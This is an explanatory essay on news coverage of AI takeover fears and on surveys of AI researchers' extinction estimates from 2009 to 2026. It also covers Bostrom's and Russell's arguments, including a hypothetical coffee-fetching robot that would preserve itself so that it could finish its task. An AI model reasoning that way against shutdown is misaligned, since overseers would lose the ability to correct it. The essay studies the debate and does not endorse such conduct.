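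Most of the alarm in *The New York Times* came from Markoff's selection of material. He put the panel's subject and its nearer-term worries first and reported its scepticism lower down, under a headline that contradicted it. By contrast, nothing in the panel's instructions or interim report supports the London story's revolt by killer robots, and that story's claim that criminals were already using AI viruses contradicts the chairs' account. PTI added little, but in condensing Arlidge's story it cut much of the material that might have made a reader doubt the headline.

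The chairs also erred in describing loss of control as a concern of the public and of science fiction. AAAI's instructions had cited Good, a distinguished statistician, and the leader of the relevant group expected machines to surpass people. A newspaper that printed the panel's conclusions faithfully would have given readers a fair account of the panel's majority opinion, but a poor idea of who disagreed and why.

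### What followed

The 2012 reprint included replies from two people who took the long-term scenarios more seriously. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. He argued in *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* that a breakthrough might come fairly soon, called deep learning (neural networks with many layers) a promising line of research, and warned that dismissing the scenarios might be a historic mistake. Vinge, who was calmer, welcomed the panel's emphasis on collaboration between people and machines. He thought no one needed to "cry in the wilderness", because more and more people would join the effort anyway, mostly for happy reasons.

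Within about five years, opinion in the field had shifted. Selman recalled in his slides that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action" and had considered warnings from outside AI too alarmist. He wrote that many researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally learning to see and hear. He added that researchers had not predicted the success of neural networks and that many had abandoned the approach. In hindsight, this weakens the panel's reassurance, since its members were judging distant developments when most of them apparently did not expect the field's next big advance.

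The panel's clearest institutional legacy was a programme that Horvitz proposed at Stanford University in early 2014, which would assess AI every five years for a century. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the programme directly to the AAAI panel and made loss of control one of 18 suggested topics. He was more open-minded than the 2009 report, writing that studies might either show the feared outcomes to be infeasible or help people make them less likely. But he still worried about anxiety over loss of control, asking whether it might slow or stop valuable research. He did not say that newspaper coverage played any part in the decision, so the programme is evidence of the panel's influence rather than the press's.

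The coverage may have influenced other journalists. Fast and Horvitz found that the share of *New York Times* articles mentioning AI began to rise steeply in late 2009. They noted that the rise followed both the front-page story and a revival of neural networks, and they called its cause unclear. The timing fits either explanation, and a newspaper would have had reason to write more about a technology that was starting to work even if it had not covered Asilomar. Horvitz had also chaired the panel described in the story, so he was not a detached observer of the story's importance.

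## Hawking, Musk and Bostrom in the news, 2012 to 2016

In autumn 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a deep neural network. Technology companies rushed to hire deep-learning researchers, and in January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build AI with general abilities. Machine takeover became a regular news subject in the same years, but reporters associated it mainly with the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, none of whom built neural networks.

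### Cambridge's "Terminator centre"

In November 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the internet telephone service Skype, proposed a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The University of Cambridge's announcement said the centre would study dangers from biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and AI, and did not mention robots. Price pointed out in the announcement that gorillas are dying out because people control their environment, not because people are hostile to them, and suggested that machines might one day do the same to us. He added that nobody could predict this with certainty, which he considered a reason to study it.

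Many reporters wrote about a robot uprising instead. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture of the Terminator and reported that the scientists thought it "dangerous" to dismiss concerns about an uprising. In the closest passage of the announcement, Price had said that there would be an additional danger if significant risks went without serious study because they seemed far-fetched. The uprising framing also fits poorly with his remark, quoted in the same article, that future machines might be "not malicious" but have interests that "don't include us".

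Tallinn had told Price that in his pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. The technology site The Register turned this into "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer", one of several headlines that Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, collected that week. Fox News' *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University* listed four threats the centre would study, including climate change and nuclear war, but opened with "Terminator studies" of the danger from robots.

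A reader on the online forum LessWrong checked 16 stories listed in a post by betterthanwell (2012), *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines*. Eight had a picture from the *Terminator* films. Only one, Coghlan's *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (2012) in *New Scientist*, had neither such a picture nor a mention of Arnold Schwarzenegger or HAL. It listed robots that escape human control as one hazard among several. The 16 stories were hand-picked from 119 on Google News, so the proportion with such references may have been lower overall. Hui (2012) took a sober approach in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, a report for the Associated Press. She asked whether computers could take over the world or whether this was just science fiction, and reported that Cambridge scholars thought the question deserved serious study.

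A project manager at Bostrom's institute in Oxford commented on the forum that the founders had run a deliberate "media splash". He was pleased that the term "existential risk" had reached the public at all.

### An article, a book and a demon, 2014

Hawking advised the Cambridge centre, as did Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. In May 2014 the three and another physicist, Frank Wilczek, published an article tied to *Transcendence*, a new film about a superhuman computer. They argued that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, whereas "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They wrote that people would prepare if aliens sent a message saying they would arrive in a few decades, but that hardly anyone was preparing for AI.

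The Independent published the article under the title *Stephen Hawking*. The headline and picture caption attributed its argument to Hawking, and only a line beneath the headline mentioned "a group of leading scientists". Russell, the one AI researcher among the four who wrote it, was named only in the notes at the end. The University of Cambridge (2014) described the article as a call for more research.

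Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in Britain that July. In it, he argued that a machine far more capable than people in nearly every field would be very hard to control, whatever its goal. For example, a machine whose only goal was to prove a mathematical conjecture might turn the Earth into computing hardware. Bostrom did not claim to know whether such machines would arrive within years or centuries. In August, Musk recommended the book on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *The Times* of London soon ran the headline "Artificial intelligence 'may wipe out the human race'". The book, a dense work of philosophy, reached 17th place on *The New York Times*'s list of science bestsellers.

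Musk drew much more attention at an MIT aerospace symposium on 24 October. TechNewsWorld's *Elon Musk Calls for Preventive AI Demon Wrangling* reported that he took questions for over an hour and spent only seconds on AI. When someone asked whether he planned to enter the field, he answered that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, it was "probably that", according to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*. He said he was increasingly inclined to think there should be some regulatory oversight. He then compared AI developers to the man in stories who summons a demon, sure that he can control it.

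Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that Musk had given his warning "in no uncertain terms", although Musk had called it a guess. International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* ranked AI above two dangers he had not mentioned in his answer. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quoted him more fully, including the guess and his comments on oversight. The demon comparison was Musk's own, and it was a fair image of a maker who overestimates his control, but it gave readers no reason to think that control would fail.

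### Hawking's interview with the BBC

In December 2014, the BBC's technology correspondent, Rory Cellan-Jones, interviewed Hawking about several subjects. The BBC's page for the full recording, *Stephen Hawking*, lists his new communication system first and AI last. AI came up because the British firm Swiftkey had used machine learning to improve the communication system.

Hawking said that existing, primitive forms of AI had proved very useful, but that "full" artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He said such a machine would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete and would be superseded. This was a short version of Good's intelligence explosion. Hawking gave no date or probability, and he did not explain why a machine that outperformed people would harm them. The article he had signed in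 May, which raised the question of control, made a better case.

News coverage could easily drop the condition that AI must first surpass people. The text of Associated Press' *Hawking* (2014) includes it, but the headline was "Artificial intelligence could end mankind". The Register (2014) quoted Hawking's "could", but opened by saying he was "once again predicting that artificial intelligence will spell humanity's doom". City AM's *Stephen Hawking* called the danger "the robot revolution", although nothing in his quoted answer concerned robots.

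Cellan-Jones sought other opinions for a follow-up BBC article, *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?*, which had a picture of Schwarzenegger in *Terminator 2* at the top. His main source was Ben Medlock, a computer scientist and co-founder of Swiftkey. Medlock welcomed Hawking's intervention and thought AI developers had a responsibility to consider bad consequences as well as good ones. But he said the field had a history of over-optimism and that people should take any talk of imminent full AI "with a big pinch of salt". If he disagreed with Hawking at all, it was about timing, but Hawking had not said when full AI would arrive.

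The other outside expert, the moral philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, discussed weapons that choose their own targets. Cellan-Jones then discussed driverless cars and concluded that Hawking's scenario might be "a distant nightmare" while questions about today's machines were already pressing. The article was a reasonable survey of AI ethics, but the experts added for balance did not explain why a more capable machine might be hard to control, which was the main gap in Hawking's answer. Russell or Bostrom could have explained it, but the article did not quote them.

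### A letter about research priorities

Tegmark, Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 to reduce existential risks. In January 2015 the institute and the Cambridge centre held a private conference for AI researchers, which Tallinn funded, according to CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*. An open letter followed, written mainly by the institute's founders and Russell.

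The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), is mild. It describes progress in speech recognition, translation and self-driving vehicles, and suggests that AI might help end disease and poverty. It recommends more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It cites the AAAI panel as a similar earlier effort. It does not mention extinction, superintelligence or robots, and its only hint of danger is the phrase "potential pitfalls".

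People who disagreed about takeover could therefore all sign the letter. Yudkowsky and Bostrom signed, as did LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who later polled researchers to rebut Bostrom. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel, also signed. A signature showed only that the signer thought the research worthwhile, so a careful coder would not count the letter as alarm or reassurance.

Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, reported on the open letter for the technology site CNET. He began with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", which he said was decades away, and wrote that the signatories were pledging to keep AI from growing beyond human control, though the letter contains no pledge. The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) had the subheading "*Cough* Don't enslave us *cough*". IFLScience wrote in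 a picture caption that leading thinkers wanted to "prevent the creation of terminators". The news agency AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety* (2015) was restrained, but one site ran it with a photograph of a humanoid robot.

Reporters drew the theme of doom from the letter's context. ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* noted that Hawking had warned a month earlier of the end of humanity. The Register quoted the institute's mission of "mitigating existential risks". This context was relevant, and the longer document attached to the letter did discuss losing control of superintelligent machines, along with many other topics, such as employment, law and computer security. A reporter could fairly have written that people worried about takeover had organised a letter that many other researchers also supported. But reporters wrongly attributed the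 organisers' worry to everyone who signed, much as the 2009 *New York Times* headline had attributed AAAI's question to its panel.

*Popular Science*'s *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) blamed "willfully ignorant journalists". It pointed out that neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted any of the researchers behind the letter, although the letter ended by inviting questions to Tegmark. The institute seemed less troubled, since its own announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), listed CNET's story and the *Popular Science* attack side by side as sample coverage.

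### The letter on autonomous weapons

On 28 July 2015 the institute released another open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) reported that more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers had called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They feared an arms race among armies, not a takeover. In *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015), Russell told GBH that robots hunting people were "repulsive" and could provoke a backlash against AI research.

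GBH, an American public broadcaster, described the July letter as a more forceful statement of concerns from "a similar letter in January". The January letter had not mentioned weapons, though its attached document had. The two letters were easy to confuse because the same institute had published both, and Hawking, Musk, Tallinn and Russell had signed both. The campaigners' language added to the confusion. *Open letter* (2015), an article one of them wrote for The Conversation, had a headline about stopping "killer robots", the phrase newspapers had used for the supposed revolt in 2009. A reader who remembered only that Hawking and a thousand scientists had warned about killer robots would have combined a request for safety research, a proposed arms treaty and a personal prediction about the end of the human race.

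### Overpopulation on Mars

The most quoted reassurance came from Andrew Ng, a member of the Asilomar panel who was now chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu. In March 2015 he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He said killer robots might exist in the far future, but he saw no productive way to work on the problem yet. He also thought the issue distracted people from the jobs that automation would soon threaten.

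Rodney Brooks, the former head of MIT's AI laboratory, replied to the alarm in November 2014 with an essay, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*. He thought it was a mistake to worry that malevolent AI would be developed in the next few hundred years. In his view, people had confused real progress in one part of AI with progress towards a machine that had intentions and understood the world. Deep learning let a computer tell whether a picture showed a cat, but the computer did not know what a cat was and had no intentions towards it.

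LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory, doubted that progress would keep accelerating. He pointed out that an S-shaped curve looks exponential early on but then flattens. He also thought that machines would lack violent drives unless someone built them in. All three men worked for companies that sold or used AI, so they had an interest in keeping the public calm. But Musk, who was alarmed, had also invested in AI companies.

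Russell answered the argument that the danger was too distant to worry about with an example from nuclear physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as moonshine. Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and conceived of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day. The example shows that an eminent scientist can be badly wrong about timing, but it doesn't show that AI researchers were. Russell later replied to Ng more directly, saying that the world was in effect already planning to move everyone to Mars without asking what they would breathe there. Companies were spending heavily to build general AI, whereas nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars. In reply to LeCun's point about drives, Russell gave the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which would have a reason to preserve itself because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were dead.

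AI has since advanced much faster than Brooks expected, which has badly weakened the argument that the danger was far off. Ng's doubt that early research would be productive was a better objection, because nobody could yet describe the machines it was meant for. Some of that research did prove useful, though. In 2017 Paul Christiano, who had signed the January letter as a graduate student, helped to develop a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, and companies later used it to make chatbots more helpful and less offensive. The method has not solved the problem of controlling a machine more capable than the people judging it.

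Newspapers and magazines often reduced these arguments to a denial that robots would attack. In March 2015 *Fortune* published Sherman's *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (2015). The World Economic Forum's *No, the robots are not about to rise up and destroy us* (2016) called human-like AI "a very long-term project", in a caption under a photograph of a humanoid robot on an assembly line. Its title denied an imminent threat, but Hawking and Bostrom had not said that anything was imminent. The quotation about Mars also made Ng sound more dismissive than he was. In *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the Future of Life Institute defended him, explaining that he cared about AI safety but put nearer problems first because he expected advanced AI later.

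### Famous names and robot pictures

LeCun and others complained that many of the people warning about AI did not work on it. Impett later made a similar point about the AI safety movement in *Prometheus Wired*, a critical review of a book by Tegmark. He acknowledged that AI researchers took part but noted the prominence of physicists and wealthy industrialists.

As a physicist, Hawking was well placed to judge one part of the May article's argument, that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. His expertise did not give him special insight into how soon engineers would succeed or what goals their machines would have. But he had written the article with Russell, who did know the engineering, and it was mostly editors who put Hawking first. AFP's report on the January letter named Hawking, Tallinn and Musk, then referred to "some of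 the top minds" from universities and companies.

Hawking's fame also helped safety researchers. In *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam*, the Future of Life Institute recalled that he had "tirelessly helped us highlight the importance of long-term thinking". In *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, published by The Conversation, a computer scientist welcomed the question because someone so "high profile, able and credible" had raised it. Fame also kept Hawking's 2014 warning in circulation. The *New York Post* ran a story about it in May 2023, five years after his death, as the fact-checking site Snopes noted.

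Safety researchers objected more strongly to the pictures. According to the institute's list of myths, many AI researchers rolled their eyes at articles about Hawking and the rise of robots, which typically showed an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. Such a picture suggests that the danger comes from machines that become conscious or malicious and have bodies to fight with, but the argument that machines could take over doesn't depend on consciousness, malice or bodies.

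The blog Practical Ethics had argued in 2012 that the pictures might do lasting damage. It said people quickly dismiss a message that resembles something silly, which it called the "silliness heuristic". By its account, editors choose the Terminator because everyone recognises it, other outlets copy the story, and journalists then form their own idea of the subject from the coverage. A bland description would avoid ridicule, but few people would read it. This account is plausible, but the blog offered no experiment showing that a robot picture makes readers dismiss the risk.

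For *Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence*, Jones (2015) collected 340 articles from 2014 in four newspapers, one each from Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. He found 105 that discussed AI and its possible outcomes at length. He wrote that headlines such as "Beware killer robots" almost always came with a reference to *The Terminator*, but that the most prevalent themes were military and economic competition, including job losses. Jones coded the articles alone and did not count the references, so his claim about *The Terminator* is an informed impression.

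### Money, then official reports

The alarm led to research funding before it led to policy. Scientific American reported that it had prompted Musk to donate $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which gave grants to dozens of research teams in 2015. That December, Musk, Sam Altman and several researchers founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory, partly because they worried about who would control advanced AI.

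Governments moved more cautiously. In May 2016 the White House announced a series of public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and on 12 October it published a report. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledged the fear that superintelligent machines might escape human control, but agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that the long-term concern should have little effect on current policy, and that the best preparation was to deal with existing problems of safety, security and privacy while funding longer-term research. It also asked companies to keep the government informed about their progress towards major milestones.

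On the same day, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, after an inquiry it had opened that spring. The committee thought it too soon for general regulation but wanted careful scrutiny of AI's ethical, legal and social effects to begin at once. It recommended a standing commission on AI, based at the Alan Turing Institute in London. Most of the report was about jobs, skills, bias, accountability and research funding.

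Both reports show that policymakers had taken up AI, but only the American one reached a clear conclusion on takeover, and it agreed with the reassuring experts. It is hard to tell how much the news coverage contributed, because officials had ample reason to study AI without any warning from Hawking. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Still, the idea of takeover had reached President Barack Obama, who told *Wired* that autumn that he had advised his national security team not to worry as much yet about machines taking over the world, and to worry instead about hostile people breaking into computer systems.

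## How reporters used surveys of AI researchers

Both sides in the argument over Hawking, Musk and Bostrom claimed to know what AI researchers thought. In *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the writer Ramez Naam answered Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates by quoting AI researchers who were unworried. The blog Slate Star Codex replied with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, which listed eminent researchers who had voiced concern.

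Lists like these show that each opinion exists, but not how common it is. Surveys are better evidence of how common an opinion is. They are also the closest thing to a standard for judging whether coverage reflected expert opinion, though they are easy to misreport.

### Four groups of experts, 2012 to 2013

Around 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016) mentioned this poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, where they reported their own survey, first summarised in 2014.

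Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31 per cent) replied. Respondents had to assume that machines able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person would exist one day. The question was "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" Each respondent divided 100 per cent among five outcomes, the worst of which was "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives the average probabilities.

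| Group | Replies | Extremely bad | Bad on balance | Good or extremely good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% | 17% | 41% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% | 12% | 53% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 6% | 13% | 61% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% | 13% | 60% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 18% | 13% | 52% |

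Müller and Bostrom summarised their survey by saying that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. A reporter who quoted this accurately could still have misled readers, because two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that one or both of the philosophers had organised or hosted. The most-cited researchers put the chance of a bad outcome at about one in five, and of catastrophe at less than one in ten.

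The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" from Müller and Bostrom. They then pressed 28 other people who had not replied, to see whether non-respondents were more sceptical about when advanced AI would arrive. Only three answered, which was too few to tell.

Some writers used the survey carefully. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) presented the views of the most-cited scientists to general readers. The article predicted that human-level machines would arrive later than AI scientists expected, and argued for starting safety research early because it might take decades.

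### A poll about dates, a headline about danger

Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, blamed Bostrom's book for alarming headlines and doubted its survey data, so he arranged another poll. In March 2016 AAAI, the society behind the Asilomar panel, sent one question to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for sustained contributions. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and continued: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows (41 per cent) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never.

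*MIT Technology Review* published the results that September under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", but nobody had asked the fellows whether superintelligence was a threat. Etzioni had combined the people who answered "more than 25 years" with those who answered "never", and concluded that for 92.5 per cent of the fellows superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He could also have combined every answer except "never" and reported that 75 per cent expected superintelligence at some point.

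Etzioni's text, which the text-to-speech site Woord reposted, was more careful than the headline. He acknowledged that survey results depend on how questions are phrased and who is asked, and he listed the potential risk of superintelligence among valid concerns. He argued mainly that the problem was not urgent, and he told the online magazine Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 to 100 years.

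The headline spread more widely than that claim. The bioethics site BioEdge kept to timing when it introduced the poll, asking whether readers would live long enough for superintelligent machines to enslave them. But *The fearless side of the great debate* (2017), a web page on AI ethics, cited Etzioni's article as evidence that most mainstream AI researchers thought doomsday concerns were unfounded.

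Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni's reading counted a leading proponent of safety research as an expert who saw no threat. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Bostrom had never called superintelligence imminent, and that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also saw no conflict between the two surveys. Over half of Bostrom's respondents had thought it would take more than 25 years to reach a 50% chance of merely human-level machines, so most people would naturally place superintelligence more than 25 years away too.

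Dafoe and Russell noted that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked about danger, and that more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied had given at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. This is a fair reply to Etzioni's headline, but the group had only 29 people, and on average they thought a merely bad outcome more likely than a catastrophe. They also suggested that Etzioni's headline could have been that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That would have been an exaggeration too, since people can expect something without thinking it inevitable.

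Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016 and apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed with his critics that claims about risk should rest on data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and wrote that "time will tell" on the rest. He did not answer the objection that his poll had asked only about dates. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises a later article for the magazine, in which he proposed warning signs that advanced AI was close, such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors.

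### The conference surveys, 2016 to 2023

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led a series of much larger surveys of people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Dafoe worked on the first, in 2016, when 352 of 1,634 researchers replied (21 per cent). The 2022 survey drew 738 replies (17 per cent). In October 2023 Grace's team widened the pool and offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 of the 18,459 people it could reach replied (15 per cent).

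*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) presented the team's first results. Its title concerned timing, but the survey had also asked how good or bad the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence would be. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance of an extremely good outcome and a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad one, "e.g., human extinction". Forty-eight per cent said society should give research on reducing AI's risks a higher priority, and 12 per cent said a lower one. But few considered the work urgent. The blog Slate Star Codex noted that 63 per cent thought work on misaligned goals was less valuable at that time than work on other problems in AI.

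In the later surveys, Grace's team also asked directly about extinction, randomly assigning respondents to slightly different versions of the question. One group estimated the chance of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and another the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would have that result. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 answers.

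| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming that machines outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last question comes closest to machine takeover. *New Scientist* reported the survey in January 2024 under the headline "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists". The headline presented the median answer of a divided group as a view that scientists shared. It also left out disempowerment, the part of the question that covers a takeover people survive.

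### What "half gave at least 10 per cent" means

Suppose ten researchers estimate the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5 per cent, and the mean is 16.2 per cent. Both match the real results for the question about future AI advances.

A reporter could truthfully write that the average estimate was 16 per cent, that the median researcher said 5 per cent, that four in ten saw at least a 10 per cent chance, or that six in ten put it at 5 per cent or less. If the most worried person had said 20 per cent instead of 80, the average would drop to 10.2 per cent, but the other three figures would stay the same. A reporter who wrote "Experts give a 10 per cent chance" would be wrong, because only one of the ten gave that answer.

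"Half of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance" means nearly the same as "the median answer was 10 per cent". In both, 10 per cent is the middle answer, although "at least" makes it sound like the minimum. Neither statement means that half of experts expect extinction.

In 2023 the statement was true only of the question about control, where 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of 10 per cent or more. On the general question about outcomes, 38 per cent did. Even Grace and colleagues misstated the result once, writing that up to 51.4 per cent of respondents had estimated "a greater than 10% chance". The median was exactly 10 per cent, so no more than half can have answered above 10, and the 51.4 per cent must include people who answered exactly 10.

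The best-known version of the claim came from the 2022 survey. In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in *The New York Times* that more than 700 researchers had taken a survey, and that half had put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. But only 162 people answered the question about control, with a median of 10 per cent. Another 149 answered the question about future AI advances, with a median of 5 per cent. The essay was not far off, since 48 per cent of respondents to the general question gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. But it did not mention that the median was half as high under a different wording.

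Specialists make similar choices when they report survey results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes the 2023 survey's mean of 14.4 per cent but omits the median of 5 per cent. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to reword a report on its expert panel in November 2025. The report had presented 23 per cent as the probability of rapid AI progress, but that figure was the experts' average answer when asked what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid.

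### Objections to the surveys

Non-response bias arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of Grace's question to people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard on the subject. Their median answer was around 50 per cent, ten times the AI researchers' median, although differences in wording and date may explain part of the gap.

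The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, is an example of the opposite kind of selection. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that he read Grace's questions in 2023 and declined to take part because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace answered such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have left in protest at the extinction questions. People who had barely thought about the social effects of superhuman machines had the same median answer, 5 per cent, as everyone else.

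That last point is good evidence that committed safety researchers did not produce the result, but weaker evidence about sceptics who stayed away. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10 per cent of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions, though she doubts that so many did. If all of them would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents resembled respondents, about 53 per cent of the researchers would still have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 58 per cent of actual respondents. The median answer would still be at least 5 per cent, but only if most non-respondents were busy rather than sceptical.

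Question wording is a more serious problem. In both 2022 and 2023, respondents gave a higher median probability to extinction through loss of control of AI than to extinction from AI in general, even though the first is one form of the second and cannot be likelier. Questions about timing gave even stranger results. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance to machines being able to do every occupation until 2116. Grace and colleagues reported these effects themselves and vary their questions to detect them. They also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were almost six orders of magnitude lower when they saw the odds of other unlikely events first. They suggest that AI researchers' training might limit this effect but did not test this.

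Critics also object that AI researchers are not trained forecasters. Grace and colleagues agree, and warn against treating the answers as a reliable guide to the truth. In 2023 the respondents thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but AI was solving famous open problems by 2026. Skill at building AI also does not bring familiarity with arguments about its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

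In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the data journalist Shendruk (2026) complained that putting a percentage on a guess makes it sound scientific. Grace's best reply is that the surveys disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. They can do this even if every estimate is wrong, because they are better evidence of what researchers believe than of what will happen.

### The newest surveys

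O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies, about 4 per cent of those invited. Their reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, fewer than named misinformation (9 per cent), jobs (7 per cent) or hype (5 per cent). Most respondents (87 per cent) thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks.

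O'Donovan and colleagues think Grace's questions hide researchers' uncertainty and leave no room for other concerns. But their question measures priorities rather than beliefs about takeover, and someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction this century may still worry most about fraud this year. They also counted worries about "alignment and control" separately, at 4 per cent, and some of those worries probably concern takeover. The two surveys are compatible, since 86 per cent of Grace's respondents in 2023 thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

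AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. In November 2026 Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, Grace had asked researchers which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, and 35 per cent chose a slower pace and 38 per cent a faster one. Opinion may well have shifted, but the questions also differed, since Grace did not offer stopping as an option. Support for slowing down also doesn't show how dangerous researchers think AI is, as they might want more time to deal with job losses.

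### What accurate balance would have looked like

Reporters covering Joy in 2000 or the Asilomar panel in 2009 had no recent survey of researchers' views on the danger. The best evidence on timing was a vote at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, later published by Müller and Bostrom, in which 100 of 123 people thought that machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Reporters in 2009 should therefore have given most of their space to reassurance about timing and presented worried researchers as a minority.

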